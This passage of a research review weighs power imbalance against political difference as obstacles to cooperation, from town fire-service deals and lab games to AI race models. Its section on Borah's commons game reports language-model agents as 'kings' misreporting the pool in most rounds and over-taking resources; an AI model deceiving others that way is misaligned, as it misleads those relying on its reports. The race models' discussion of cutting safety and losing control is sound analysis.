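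Partner selection causes a different problem. Suppose that 100 pairs of councils have similar politics and 100 have different politics. Sixty of the similar pairs and ten of the different pairs start negotiating, and 80 percent of each group then sign. A researcher who studied only the negotiations would find that politics made no difference, although 48 similar pairs signed and only 8 different pairs did.

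The Swiss votes have this weakness because local politicians chose whom to negotiate with and had little reason to pursue a merger their voters would reject. Very unequal coalitions probably never reached a vote. The study argues that size and wealth would matter even more if a higher level of government had put the coalitions together. That is plausible, but politics could also matter more in that case, so the argument doesn't help rank them.

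Existing members of international organisations can also choose whom to admit. Davis and Pratt (2020) show that states have long favoured countries with similar foreign policy interests when admitting members to economic organisations. If two countries share few memberships, one of them may have been unwilling to join, or existing members may have kept it out. Only the first case shows that something deterred a country from cooperating.

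Finally, the causes are correlated, and statistical controls don't always separate their effects. If democracies trade more with each other, and trade leads them to form organisations, then part of democracy's effect comes through trade. Controlling for trade removes that part from the estimate and makes democracy look less important than it is. It would also understate the effect of power imbalance if weak countries traded less with strong ones because they feared dependence.

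Places can also become alike because people move to the ones that suit them. Bhatti and Hansen (2011), in *Who 'marries' whom?*, reduced this problem by studying a Danish reform that forced 239 of 271 municipalities to merge. They could examine which municipalities ended up together before people had years to move in response to the new borders. But because these municipalities could not stay independent, the study can show which partners they preferred, but not how many would have refused all of them.

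### An experiment that could test the claim

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking councillors and senior officials from municipalities of many sizes whether they would accept a series of hypothetical offers to share a fire service. A computer would choose each feature of the offer at random and independently, including the neighbour's size and politics, so large neighbours would be no more likely than small ones to have rival politics.

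| Feature of the offer | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Neighbour's population | A fifth of the respondent's own, equal, 5 times as large, 20 times as large |
| Neighbour's governing party | Same, rival |
| Crew the neighbour wants | Same as the respondent's council wants, different |
| Yearly saving per resident | None, 25, 50 or 100 euros |

Every offer would state that votes on the joint board are proportional to population. Otherwise some respondents would assume a large neighbour could outvote them, while others would assume equal votes. The offers need to list party and policy on separate lines because a party label can make people expect a disagreement over the service, and the experiment should show which of the two they mind.

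The two obstacles can be compared by the savings needed to offset each one. Suppose a neighbour 20 times as large lowers acceptance by 12 points, a rival party lowers it by 6, and every 10 euros of savings raises it by 2. It would then take 60 euros of savings to offset the difference in size and 30 to offset the difference in party.

The main comparison should use the typical size gap between real neighbours, which may be closer to a factor of three than a factor of 20. A separate test should cover larger gaps. If weaker partners needed more compensation for a typical gap in power than for a typical political difference, that would support the claim that imbalance deters cooperation more.

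Respondents from large municipalities are as important as those from small ones, because fear of domination should appear mainly in small municipalities' answers, while dislike of a rival party should appear in both. If a dominant partner helps cooperation, some small municipalities should prefer the larger neighbour when the savings are the same. The experiment could also check whether a neighbour's size matters more when its politics differ, since Henry's results suggest that political agreement affects how people respond to power.

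Such a study would need about 3,100 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 5 percentage points, assuming two versions of each feature and acceptance near 50 percent. It would need about twice as many to detect a 5-point difference between the effects of size and party. If each person judged eight offers, that would require nearly 800 respondents, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

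These answers would still measure only stated willingness. A government that funds shared services could test actual cooperation by choosing at random which neighbour each council may approach as a grant partner, then recording who signs and how much each partner contributes. But real neighbours differ in politics as well as size, so the researchers would need enough cities run by each party to tell the two effects apart.

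## Whether protection against the stronger partner removes the effect

A councillor who turns down a joint fire service with a much larger city may object to the city's size, or only to the fact that the city could outvote her town. A different voting rule might change her mind if her only objection is to being outvoted, but no contract would if she objects to the city's size.

Those who think weaker partners hold back from cooperating and those who think a dominant partner can help disagree mostly about whether protection against the stronger partner removes the weaker ones' reluctance. Pedersen, who takes the second view, accepts that small states fear large ones, but he thinks a large state can overcome that fear by accepting limits on its own freedom of action. If he is right, imbalance deters cooperation only where such limits are missing or nobody believes in them.

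### Unequal players in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign inequality at random among strangers who know nothing about each other's politics, so party affiliation and old hostilities can't explain the results. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues did this with a two-player public goods game in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019). They varied each player's endowment and productivity, which is the factor by which the experimenter multiplies a player's contribution before splitting the pool equally. A more productive player is like a fire department that does more with the same budget.

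Full cooperation, in which both players always contribute everything, can last only if neither gains by stopping. For a player with endowment e₁ and productivity r₁, whose partner has e₂ and r₂, this requires

δ × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2) × e₁

where δ is now the chance of another round. The right side is what the player saves by withholding her contribution. The left side is what her partner's contribution is worth to her, weighted by the chance of another round.

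The experiment set the two productivities at either 1.6 each or 1.9 and 1.3, and gave the richer player three times the endowment of the poorer one. With these numbers, the condition gives the following thresholds.

| What differs between the players | Lowest chance of another round at which full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| Productivity only | 0.37 |
| Endowment only | 0.75 |
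| Both, and the richer player is more productive | 0.23 |
| Both, and the richer player is less productive | None is high enough |

Wherever endowments differ, the richer player has the stronger reason to stop contributing, because the poorer player contributes so little that losing that contribution is a weak threat. In the last row, where the endowments are 36 and 12, the richer player would prefer that nobody contributed, because full cooperation leaves each player with 34.8, less than the 36 the richer one started with.

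Extreme inequality rules out full cooperation. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation can't last once one of them has more than 80 percent of the combined endowment, even if another round is certain. A city with 20 times the resources of the town next door would exceed that limit, with about 95 percent of the combined resources.

Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs finished the game, about 40 in each of five treatments. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and both players knew all the endowments and productivities. Pairs contributed substantially more when the richer player was more productive than when the poorer player was. Pairs with a more productive richer player also earned the largest surplus of any treatment, including the one with equal players. This was partly because more of the money started with the more productive player, but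 the players also behaved differently. Most of the richer players in these pairs contributed the same share of their endowment as their partner, giving everything if the partner did. When the richer player was less productive, she often matched only the amount her partner contributed.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the five treatments in person with 550 people. Players contributed about 70 percent of their endowments when they were equal or when the richer player was more productive, but about 55 percent when the richer player was less productive. Hilbe worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent, but it used a very different group of participants.

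Wang and colleagues also tested a game in which contributions bring no benefit until their total reaches a threshold. Many shared commitments work this way. A half-built fire station, for example, is of little use. Suppose the players have 36 and 12, are equally productive, and each receive 20 if they contribute a total of 24. If each gives 12, the richer player ends up with 44 and the poorer with 20. If each gives half of what they have instead, they end up with 38 and 26. Both do better under either plan than with no deal, but they have reason to disagree about which is fair.

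In this game, pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often, even when the richer player was more productive. The problem was worst in the early rounds, when many pairs gave too much or too little. Groups of four had the same problem, and it persisted. So inequality can reduce cooperation even when neither player can exploit the other, because it gives them different ideas of a fair contribution.

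Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, asked groups to reach a fixed target through successive contributions. If a group failed, its players faced a 50 percent chance of losing all their remaining money. Unequal endowments made success less likely, while communication made it much more likely. In successful groups, the richer players tended to signal early that they would give more, and the inequality had largely disappeared by the end.

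This result offers some hope that safeguards work, although communication is a weak safeguard because a player who fears that a richer partner will break its word gains little from another promise. The large benefit from communication suggests that these groups failed mainly because members did not know who would pay, and less because the poor feared the rich.

Xu (2023), in *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, reviews many experiments and finds compelling evidence that inequality undermines trust and discourages cooperation. The results of Hauser and colleagues are a fairly narrow exception, since they depend on the richer player being more productive and on every contribution adding to the return.

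In the games used by Hauser, Wang and their colleagues, players could not refuse a partner, and the richer player had no control over the poorer one's decisions. These games are therefore better evidence about unequal resources than about unequal influence.

### Avoiding a bully

*Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population in which the stronger party wins any fight. In most of the simulations, 20 agents (simple programs that learn from their payoffs) repeatedly visit one another. At each visit, both agents want the same thing, and each either fights for it or yields. The table shows the payoffs, with the stronger agent's first.

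| | Weaker agent fights | Weaker agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger agent fights** | *f*, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| **Stronger agent yields** | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Rank affects the payoffs only when both agents fight. The stronger one then gets *f*, which Foley and colleagues vary between 0 and 1, and the weaker one gets nothing.

When *f* is below 0.4, even the strongest agent does better by yielding to an opponent that fights. The agents can then settle on a convention, for example that hosts yield and visitors take. Under that convention, an agent that visits as often as it hosts earns 1 as a visitor and 0.4 as a host. Its average of 0.7 is more than it would get by always sharing. When *f* is above 0.4, the strongest agent does better by fighting, whatever its opponent does.

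If the agents meet at random, more of them become bullies in this sense as *f* rises. When *f* reaches around 0.7, the convention collapses, and the top half of the population always fights while the bottom half always yields.

Letting agents choose whom to visit prevents the collapse. Visiting a weaker agent that yields gives a payoff of 1, whereas visiting a stronger one that fights gives at most 0.4. Agents repeat the visits that gave high payoffs, so the stronger agents that fight soon have no visitors. Most of the population keeps to the convention however large *f* is, and no more than about a fifth of the agents always fight. Lower-ranked agents end up with higher payoffs than higher-ranked ones because they host more visitors.

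Foley and colleagues also let rank depend on past earnings. An agent that hosts many visitors grows rich, rises in rank and starts to fight. The others then avoid it, and its rank falls.

If real partners behaved like this, the freedom to go elsewhere would protect a weak partner without any written safeguard. But an agent in the model can't turn a visitor away, so a bully can still visit a weaker agent and take what it wants. An agent that gives way to every stronger visitor also counts as following the convention, although few people would call a town cooperative just for always giving in to the city.

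Real partners may also choose each other for reasons other than good behaviour. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023) points out that people select partners partly by endowment and productivity. The rich and productive may then pair up with each other, leaving the poor to cooperate among themselves with fewer resources. Towns also have little choice of partners, because each has only a few neighbours and none of them can move.

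### When the weaker side can punish

A partner with no alternative to the partnership may still be able to punish. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a population divided into two groups, where contributors can fine free-riders from the other group but not from their own.

Suppose five randomly drawn people play together, and a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.4 to the contributor. Free-riding then saves 0.6. If the two groups are equally large and everyone else contributes, a free-rider faces two members of the other group on average, so each of them must impose a fine above 0.3 to make contributing worthwhile. If members of one group can fine only 0.2 each, members of the other group will free-ride.

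A smaller group needs larger fines. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, a free-rider from the larger group meets only 0.4 of its members on average, and each fine has to exceed 1.5. Feng and colleagues find that balanced punishment sustains cooperation and that cooperation breaks down as the balance is lost. In this model, two groups of very different size can still cooperate if the smaller one has strong enough sanctions. This supports, in theory only, the idea that imbalance does harm only without safeguards.

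### Language models under a boss or a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests several degrees of dominance with language models. Four agents running on the same model draw money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The agents can therefore take $60 a round between them, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool.

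Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. Taking another $3 earns it $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, so in any single round it gains by taking more, at the others' expense.

Borah tested eleven models in four variants of the game. The table covers the six models in the main results, with five runs of each model in each variant. An equality score of 1 means that all four agents earned the same.

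| Variant | Powers of the dominant agent | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Equality of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | No dominant agent | 27 of 30 | 11.5 | 0.99 |
| Boss | Sees the others' choices and moves last, with the same $30 limit as everyone else | 14 of 30 | 8.2 | 0.95 |
| King | Moves last and may take everything that is left | 7 of 30 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
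| King who reports the pool | Also tells the others how large the pool is, truthfully or not | 4 of 30 | 3.8 | 0.79 |

The boss and the king both move last, but only the boss has a limit on what it can take. The limit works like a safeguard, and the pool lasted in twice as many runs with it as without it. The pool still survived less often than among equals, so having one agent move last did damage even with the limit. Across all eleven models, a boss reduced the survival rate by about 35 percent and a king by about 73 percent.

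In the fourth variant, which had no outside verification, kings gave a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The false figures were usually too low, which encouraged the others to take less. Surviving runs fell from seven to four, but that drop is too small to show how much harm the false reports did.

The GPT-5 runs come closest to showing weaker partners withholding cooperation. The pool survived every run with a boss and none with a king. Subordinate agents took more than a sustainable share in 8 percent of their turns under a boss and 64 percent under a king. Their written reasoning also changed, and they often described restraint as futile when the king had no limit. GPT-4o, an older model, sustained the pool in every run with a king, so the king's powers alone did not decide the outcome.

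Such agents let a researcher easily change one rule and keep everything else the same. For example, when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models, they behaved almost exactly as before, so their behavior was not simply an imitation of characters in stories.

The agents have serious limits as stand-ins for organisations, though. They can't refuse to play, which is the decision that matters most for whether imbalance deters cooperation. They also can't talk, form coalitions or impose sanctions, and they aren't accountable to voters or colleagues. Results also varied between models. Human kings in an earlier experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker took an average of $18 in a one-round game, while the six models' first-round averages ranged from about $13 to $73. Another model might have produced a different result, and none of these results shows what a town council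 would do.

### Votes

Votes are the most obvious safeguard in a real agreement. The OECD considers fair representation of municipalities of different sizes essential for effective cooperation, but more than one voting rule could be considered fair when, for example, the city of 40,000 shares a fire service with three towns of 2,000 each.

| Rule | Votes (city, each town) | Who can pass a proposal |
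|---|---|---|
| By population | 20, 1 | The city alone |
| Equal | 1, 1 | The three towns together, without the city |
| Weighted, with a cap | 3, 1 | The city with at least one town |

Under equal votes, towns with 13 percent of the people could decide how to spend mostly city money, so the city might well refuse. The capped rule gives the city three of the six votes, one short of a majority, so neither the city nor the towns can act alone.

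Votes protect a weaker partner only in matters that the partners settle by voting. The Inter-American Development Bank is an example. The United States was by far the largest contributor, but the Latin American borrowers together held a majority of the votes, and the bank has lasted since 1959. Nicaragua ran into the limits of this protection when it sought a loan in the mid-1980s. The United States did not need a majority on the board, because Congress could withhold money the bank relied on.

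It is also unclear whether the borrowers would have stayed away without their majority. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on members' financial contributions, so rich countries have much more say, yet nearly every country has joined. Governments that badly need a lender may accept a weak position on its board.

### Vetoes

A veto gives a small partner more protection than any share of the votes short of a majority. SAARC, whose founders required unanimity, shows both a veto's appeal and its drawback. SAARC's smallest members joined quickly, as expected if the veto reassured them, but they also had other reasons to join.

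The veto may have mattered at least as much to India as to the smaller members. In a group with one very large member and several small ones, the large member is the most likely to be outvoted when all votes are equal. A veto can therefore reassure both the large member and the small ones.

The drawback of a veto is that few proposals pass. If each of seven governments independently accepts 90 percent of proposals, all seven accept only 48 percent. A veto lets a small member block a bad proposal, but it gives that member no way to make a large neighbour open its market or keep an old promise. SAARC's membership suggests that the veto worked, but the low level of trade among its members gives reason to doubt it.

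### Exit rights

An exit right works differently, by limiting how long a bad deal can last. In the earlier fire-service example, a guaranteed exit made the town willing to accept a higher risk of renegotiation. This holds only if the town still has a fire service of its own to go back to, so the right gives it little protection once it has sold its engines.

In Elkhorn, the right to leave protected the two towns that used it but put the remaining partners at risk. If four partners each pay $300,000 for a department with fixed costs and one leaves, the other three have to pay $400,000 each. One of them may then find it cheaper to leave too.

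So exit rights can encourage partners to join but also shorten the partnership. Elkhorn is evidence only for the second effect, because nobody has reported whether the towns would have signed without exit rights. Long notice periods and exit fees protect the remaining partners, but they also make exit rights less valuable to a town that wants to leave.

Mergers offer an indirect comparison, since a town usually can't leave one. The OECD observes that mergers face strong political resistance and presents cooperation as the more flexible option. But a merger also ends the town's control over everything else it does, so the inability to leave can't explain all of the resistance.

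### Outside verification

Verification helps a weaker partner that can't check for itself whether the stronger one is keeping its word. The unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons, while all the others promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the civil nuclear material of the states without weapons, but the treaty doesn't require the five to accept such inspections.

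West German and Japanese officials objected that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to the same inspectors, although the treaty would not require it. West Germany and Japan ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

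Johnson's offer addressed a specific complaint from weaker partners, and they joined. But both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, which gave them a strong reason to sign with or without inspections of American power stations. The offer also left the main inequality in place, because inspecting a civil reactor does not reduce an arsenal. Inspectors also have no power to stop the violations they report. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, after years of disputes over inspections.

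### Treaties between Russia and its neighbours

Partners often combine several safeguards in more than one agreement. Slobodchikoff's *Strategic Cooperation* examines how Russia and the other former Soviet republics cooperated despite mistrust and a large difference in power, using a database he compiled of all the bilateral treaties between Russia and each republic. He argues that economic or security needs bring such states together, and that they can build their relationship to overcome both the mistrust and the imbalance. In his account, relations are more cooperative where the two states have a strong network of treaties.

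These cases suit the question well because Russia is the much stronger partner in every pair. The presence of an imbalance therefore can't explain why some pairs cooperate more than others. If relations were equally poor in all of them, it would be hard to believe that treaties help.

The causation could run the other way, though. Governments that already get on well have more to sign treaties about, and Belarus had warmer relations with Moscow than Georgia did for reasons beyond treaty design. Ukraine also had more than ten times as many people as Moldova, so the pairs differ in how unequal they are.

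Treaties also protect a weak state only as long as the strong one respects them. Russia and Ukraine signed a friendship treaty in 1997 in which each promised to respect the other's borders, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. One pair of states can't refute Slobodchikoff's general argument, but this case is a clear example of the commitment problem, since Ukraine had no means of enforcing Russia's written promise.

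### The same imbalance with and without a safeguard

None of these cases shows what the same partners would have done without the safeguard. Comparing agreements with and without one would be misleading, because the partners with the most to fear are likely to demand the most protection. Suppose ten wary pairs of towns insist on vetoes and six of their agreements last, while ten trusting pairs do without and nine of theirs last. The veto appears to do harm, even if only three of the wary pairs' agreements would have lasted without it.

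The experiment with hypothetical offers to councillors would avoid this problem if the computer also randomly varied the terms for leaving. The table shows invented acceptance rates for small towns.

| | No exit for 20 years | May leave with its engines after a year's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of equal size | 60% | 64% |
| Neighbour 20 times as large | 45% | 61% |

Without an exit, a larger neighbour lowers acceptance by 15 points compared with an equal one. With an exit, it lowers acceptance by 3 points, so the safeguard removes four fifths of the effect. The exit also raises acceptance of offers from equal neighbours by 4 points, so part of its appeal has nothing to do with imbalance. Comparing the two kinds of offer separates this general appeal from protection against a stronger partner. If size itself were the obstacle, the gap would stay near 15 points even if the exit made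 every offer more attractive.

Such a test needs about 12,500 decisions to detect a 5-point change in the gap, four times as many as are needed to detect a 5-point effect of size alone.

The offers should also vary whether the city promises the exit or state law guarantees it. If small towns hold back because they expect the city to break its word, the legal guarantee should narrow the gap more than the promise does. If neither changes the gap, either the councillors object to size itself or the exit is the wrong safeguard to test. Testing votes and outside audits as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

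City officials should judge the same offers, because a safeguard that attracts the town may deter the city. If the exit raises the town's acceptance from 45 to 61 percent but lowers the city's from 80 to 55 percent, the chance that both accept falls slightly, from 36 to 34 percent.

To observe actual behaviour, researchers could look for a law that changes the rules of existing partnerships. According to the OECD, 18 of its member countries have legal frameworks for joint entities run by several municipalities. If one of these countries capped the largest member's votes in such entities, the protection would change while the partners and their politics stayed the same. Small members of very unequal partnerships should then delegate more functions and leave less often. This change should be larger than in partnerships of equals, where the cap would make no difference.

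## What models of an AI race predict for developers of unequal size

The town and the city in the fire-service example produced more together than apart, but two AI developers who promise each other to test their systems for longer before release may produce nothing together. They give up time to lower the risk of an accident that would harm them both. A year's delay to a fire station costs a year's savings, while a developer that loses a year may also lose first place. In most models of an AI race, whoever finishes first takes most of the reward.

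This gives a weaker developer a reason to refuse that the town did not have. The town feared what the city might do to it after signing. A laggard (a competitor behind the leader) could refuse even if it trusted the leader completely, because a pledge that slows both equally keeps it in second place.

### A pledge between a leader and a laggard

In this example with invented numbers, a leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 100. The leader wins with probability 0.7 and the laggard with 0.3, but a disaster leaves both with nothing. Without a safety pledge, the risk of disaster is 20 percent, so the leader can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 and the laggard 24. If both keep a pledge, the risk falls to 5 percent and they can expect 66.5 and 28.5.

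If only the laggard breaks the pledge, its chance of winning rises to 50 percent and the risk of disaster rises to 12 percent. If only the leader breaks it, the leader's chance of winning rises to 85 percent and the risk of disaster rises to 15 percent. The table gives the leader's expected payoff first.

| | Laggard keeps the pledge | Laggard breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps the pledge** | 66.5, 28.5 | 44, 44 |
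| **Leader breaks it** | 72.25, 12.75 | 56, 24 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the laggard has the stronger incentive to defect. The laggard gains 15.5 by breaking a pledge that the leader keeps, while the leader gains 5.75 by breaking one that the laggard keeps.

The difference arises because a developer that will probably win has more to lose from a disaster. If the risk stayed at 5 percent, the laggard's breach would move 19 points of expected payoff from the leader to the laggard. The added risk would then destroy 7 points, with each losing half. The leader's breach would move 14.25 points the other way, but the added risk would destroy 10, of which the leader would lose 8.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the incentive to race into the effects of discounting, the harm to others and the contest itself.

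If breaking the pledge raised the laggard's chance of winning only to 0.32, its payoff would be 28.16, slightly less than the 28.5 it gets by keeping the pledge. So a laggard too far behind to catch up has no reason to break the pledge if the leader keeps it. But the leader would still gain 5.75 by breaking it, and a laggard that expected the leader to do so would race too.

Detecting breaches helps, but the laggard needs closer monitoring than the leader. Suppose each developer might notice the other's breach early enough to start racing again, leaving both with what they had before the pledge. The laggard then keeps its pledge only if the leader has at least a 77.5 percent chance of noticing a breach in time, whereas the leader keeps its pledge if the laggard has at least about a 35 percent chance.

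The leader also cannot pay the laggard to stay. The laggard needs another 15.5, but the leader would be better off without a pledge if it paid more than 10.5. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a trade in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In the example, this would remove the laggard's temptation to breach if the discoveries were worth at least 15.5 to it, sharing them lowered the leader's payoff by no more than 10.5, and the leader stopped sharing after a breach. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

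### Racing to the precipice

The example assumes how much safety each developer gives up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives how much a team would choose to give up, and many later models build on it.

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and doesn't care who succeeds when it is 0.

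Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below 0.3, for an expected payoff of at most about 0.3. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. So 0.6 is the highest safety level the leader can choose before the laggard would rather overtake it.

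The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70 percent risk of disaster. The leader cuts safety because the laggard is close behind. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution. This fits the view that a dominant partner can make restraint easier, although the leader restrains itself without any agreement.

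The result changes when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8 and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team is less safe, but it loses the race because its score is lower (0.2 against 0.8), so it cannot cause a disaster. The danger comes from races in which every team is weak, because even the winner then chooses a low safety level.

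The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, again with an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger in all three rows. They can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is wide enough, because the winner is then unlikely to be weak. Information also increases the danger. These teams use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. They have no safety pledge to check, so this result does not show whether openness would help such a pledge work.

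### Enmity between companies

Enmity is these models' closest equivalent to political difference. Between states, it reflects how much each would mind living under the other's dominance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, where enmity measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Two companies with identical politics could still have high enmity if the loser would go bankrupt, so enmity includes commercial as well as political stakes.

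The example of the leader and the laggard assumed an enmity of 1, meaning that losing was worth nothing. If losing a race that ends safely were worth 50, because the loser could still buy and use the winner's technology, the leader would do better by keeping the pledge as long as the laggard did. The laggard would still gain 4.25 by breaking it. As enmity falls and losing becomes worth more, the leader comes to prefer keeping the pledge when losing is worth about 37, and the laggard does when it is worth about 69.

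### When the laggard may win by luck

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. In practice, a weaker team sometimes has the right idea first. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) therefore let a state's chance of winning rise gradually with its lead. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly the lead affects that chance. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger state wins 65 percent of the time if decisiveness is 2 and 95 percent if it is 10.

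In a later model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck plays a smaller part in who wins. Public information about rivals' capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect outweighs the second when luck plays a large part. The earlier model's warning about openness therefore depends on its assumption that the team with the best score is certain to win.

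*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds the option of waiting. Two states learn about a technology over time and choose in each period whether to deploy it or wait. What they learn lets them deploy an equally powerful version more safely. In one illustration, if a laggard gets to deploy the best version it can build, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent risk.

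If the laggard's enmity towards the leader is low enough, or its inferior technology works poorly enough, it waits to deploy until it has caught up, so the race is safer while the gap remains. If its enmity is high and its technology works well, the laggard risks deploying before it has caught up, and the leader may deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the race is safer when the two developers are tied.

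This model gives the clearest theoretical answer to whether imbalance or political difference matters more. Higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, but a larger imbalance can raise or lower it, depending on the enmity. The model doesn't show which states would sign an agreement, because it doesn't include one.

### Choosing to pause

A pledge to pause is closer to an actual safety commitment than a freely chosen level of precaution is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against one that pauses, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. Loss of control harms both states, and the model expresses this harm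 as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

The table uses their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. It shows how much harm losing control would have to cause for each state to prefer pausing.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Laggard, if the leader races |
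|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.55 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| 90% | Any cost | 0.97 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In the first row, at a cost of 2, the leader would join a pause but the laggard would not, so both race. At a cost of 3, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Above 4.9, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard pauses too.

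A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. In the second row, at any cost between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion".

The result is similar for the invented pledge if a disaster is worse than losing. The leader keeps its word once its loss from a disaster exceeds 57.5, but the laggard does so only once its loss exceeds about 221, or 2.2 times the prize. Both calculations assume that cutting safety gives the laggard a real chance of winning, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Roussel and colleagues' preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

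Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about the laggard. They model two firms that can change their speed at any time, while research and institutions steadily raise the safe level of capability. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above that level, so a laggard can race without adding danger until it catches up with the leader.

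In the "pacing equilibrium", the laggard always races, while the leader may stop and let the laggard catch up. Both then advance only as fast as safety allows. But if safety is far behind, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much by waiting.

The leader stops only if it expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. In one example, a slightly stronger leader faces a rival that will race forever. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races, even though the difference is less than 2 percent. With the same risk and profits, the leader does better by slowing down if the laggard will slow down too.

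The danger of the race determines which outcomes are possible. Suppose that safety advances at half of top development speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and the disaster rate above the safe level is constant. If that disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing from an equal start. If it is between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace. Above 1, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium.

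Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead in private before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that, at the discount rate of 3 used in their example, firms can sustain pacing with a disclosure delay about seven times as long when the disaster rate is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. This part of their analysis starts with two equal firms, so it does not show whether a leader's secrecy does more harm than a laggard's.

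### Players who fall behind

Han and several co-authors have developed a separate family of models. In the first, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers repeatedly choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is faster and cheaper but risks a disaster for the developer that chooses it. A developer's speed depends on whether it takes precautions, so the one that skips them becomes the leader.

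*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version of the race in which developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and any developer caught skipping precautions earns nothing. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and a developer that skips them works 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers earn 1 each. If one of them skips precautions, it earns 2.4 unless it is caught, so the chance of being caught has to be above 58 percent to remove the immediate gain.

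Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race of this kind on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

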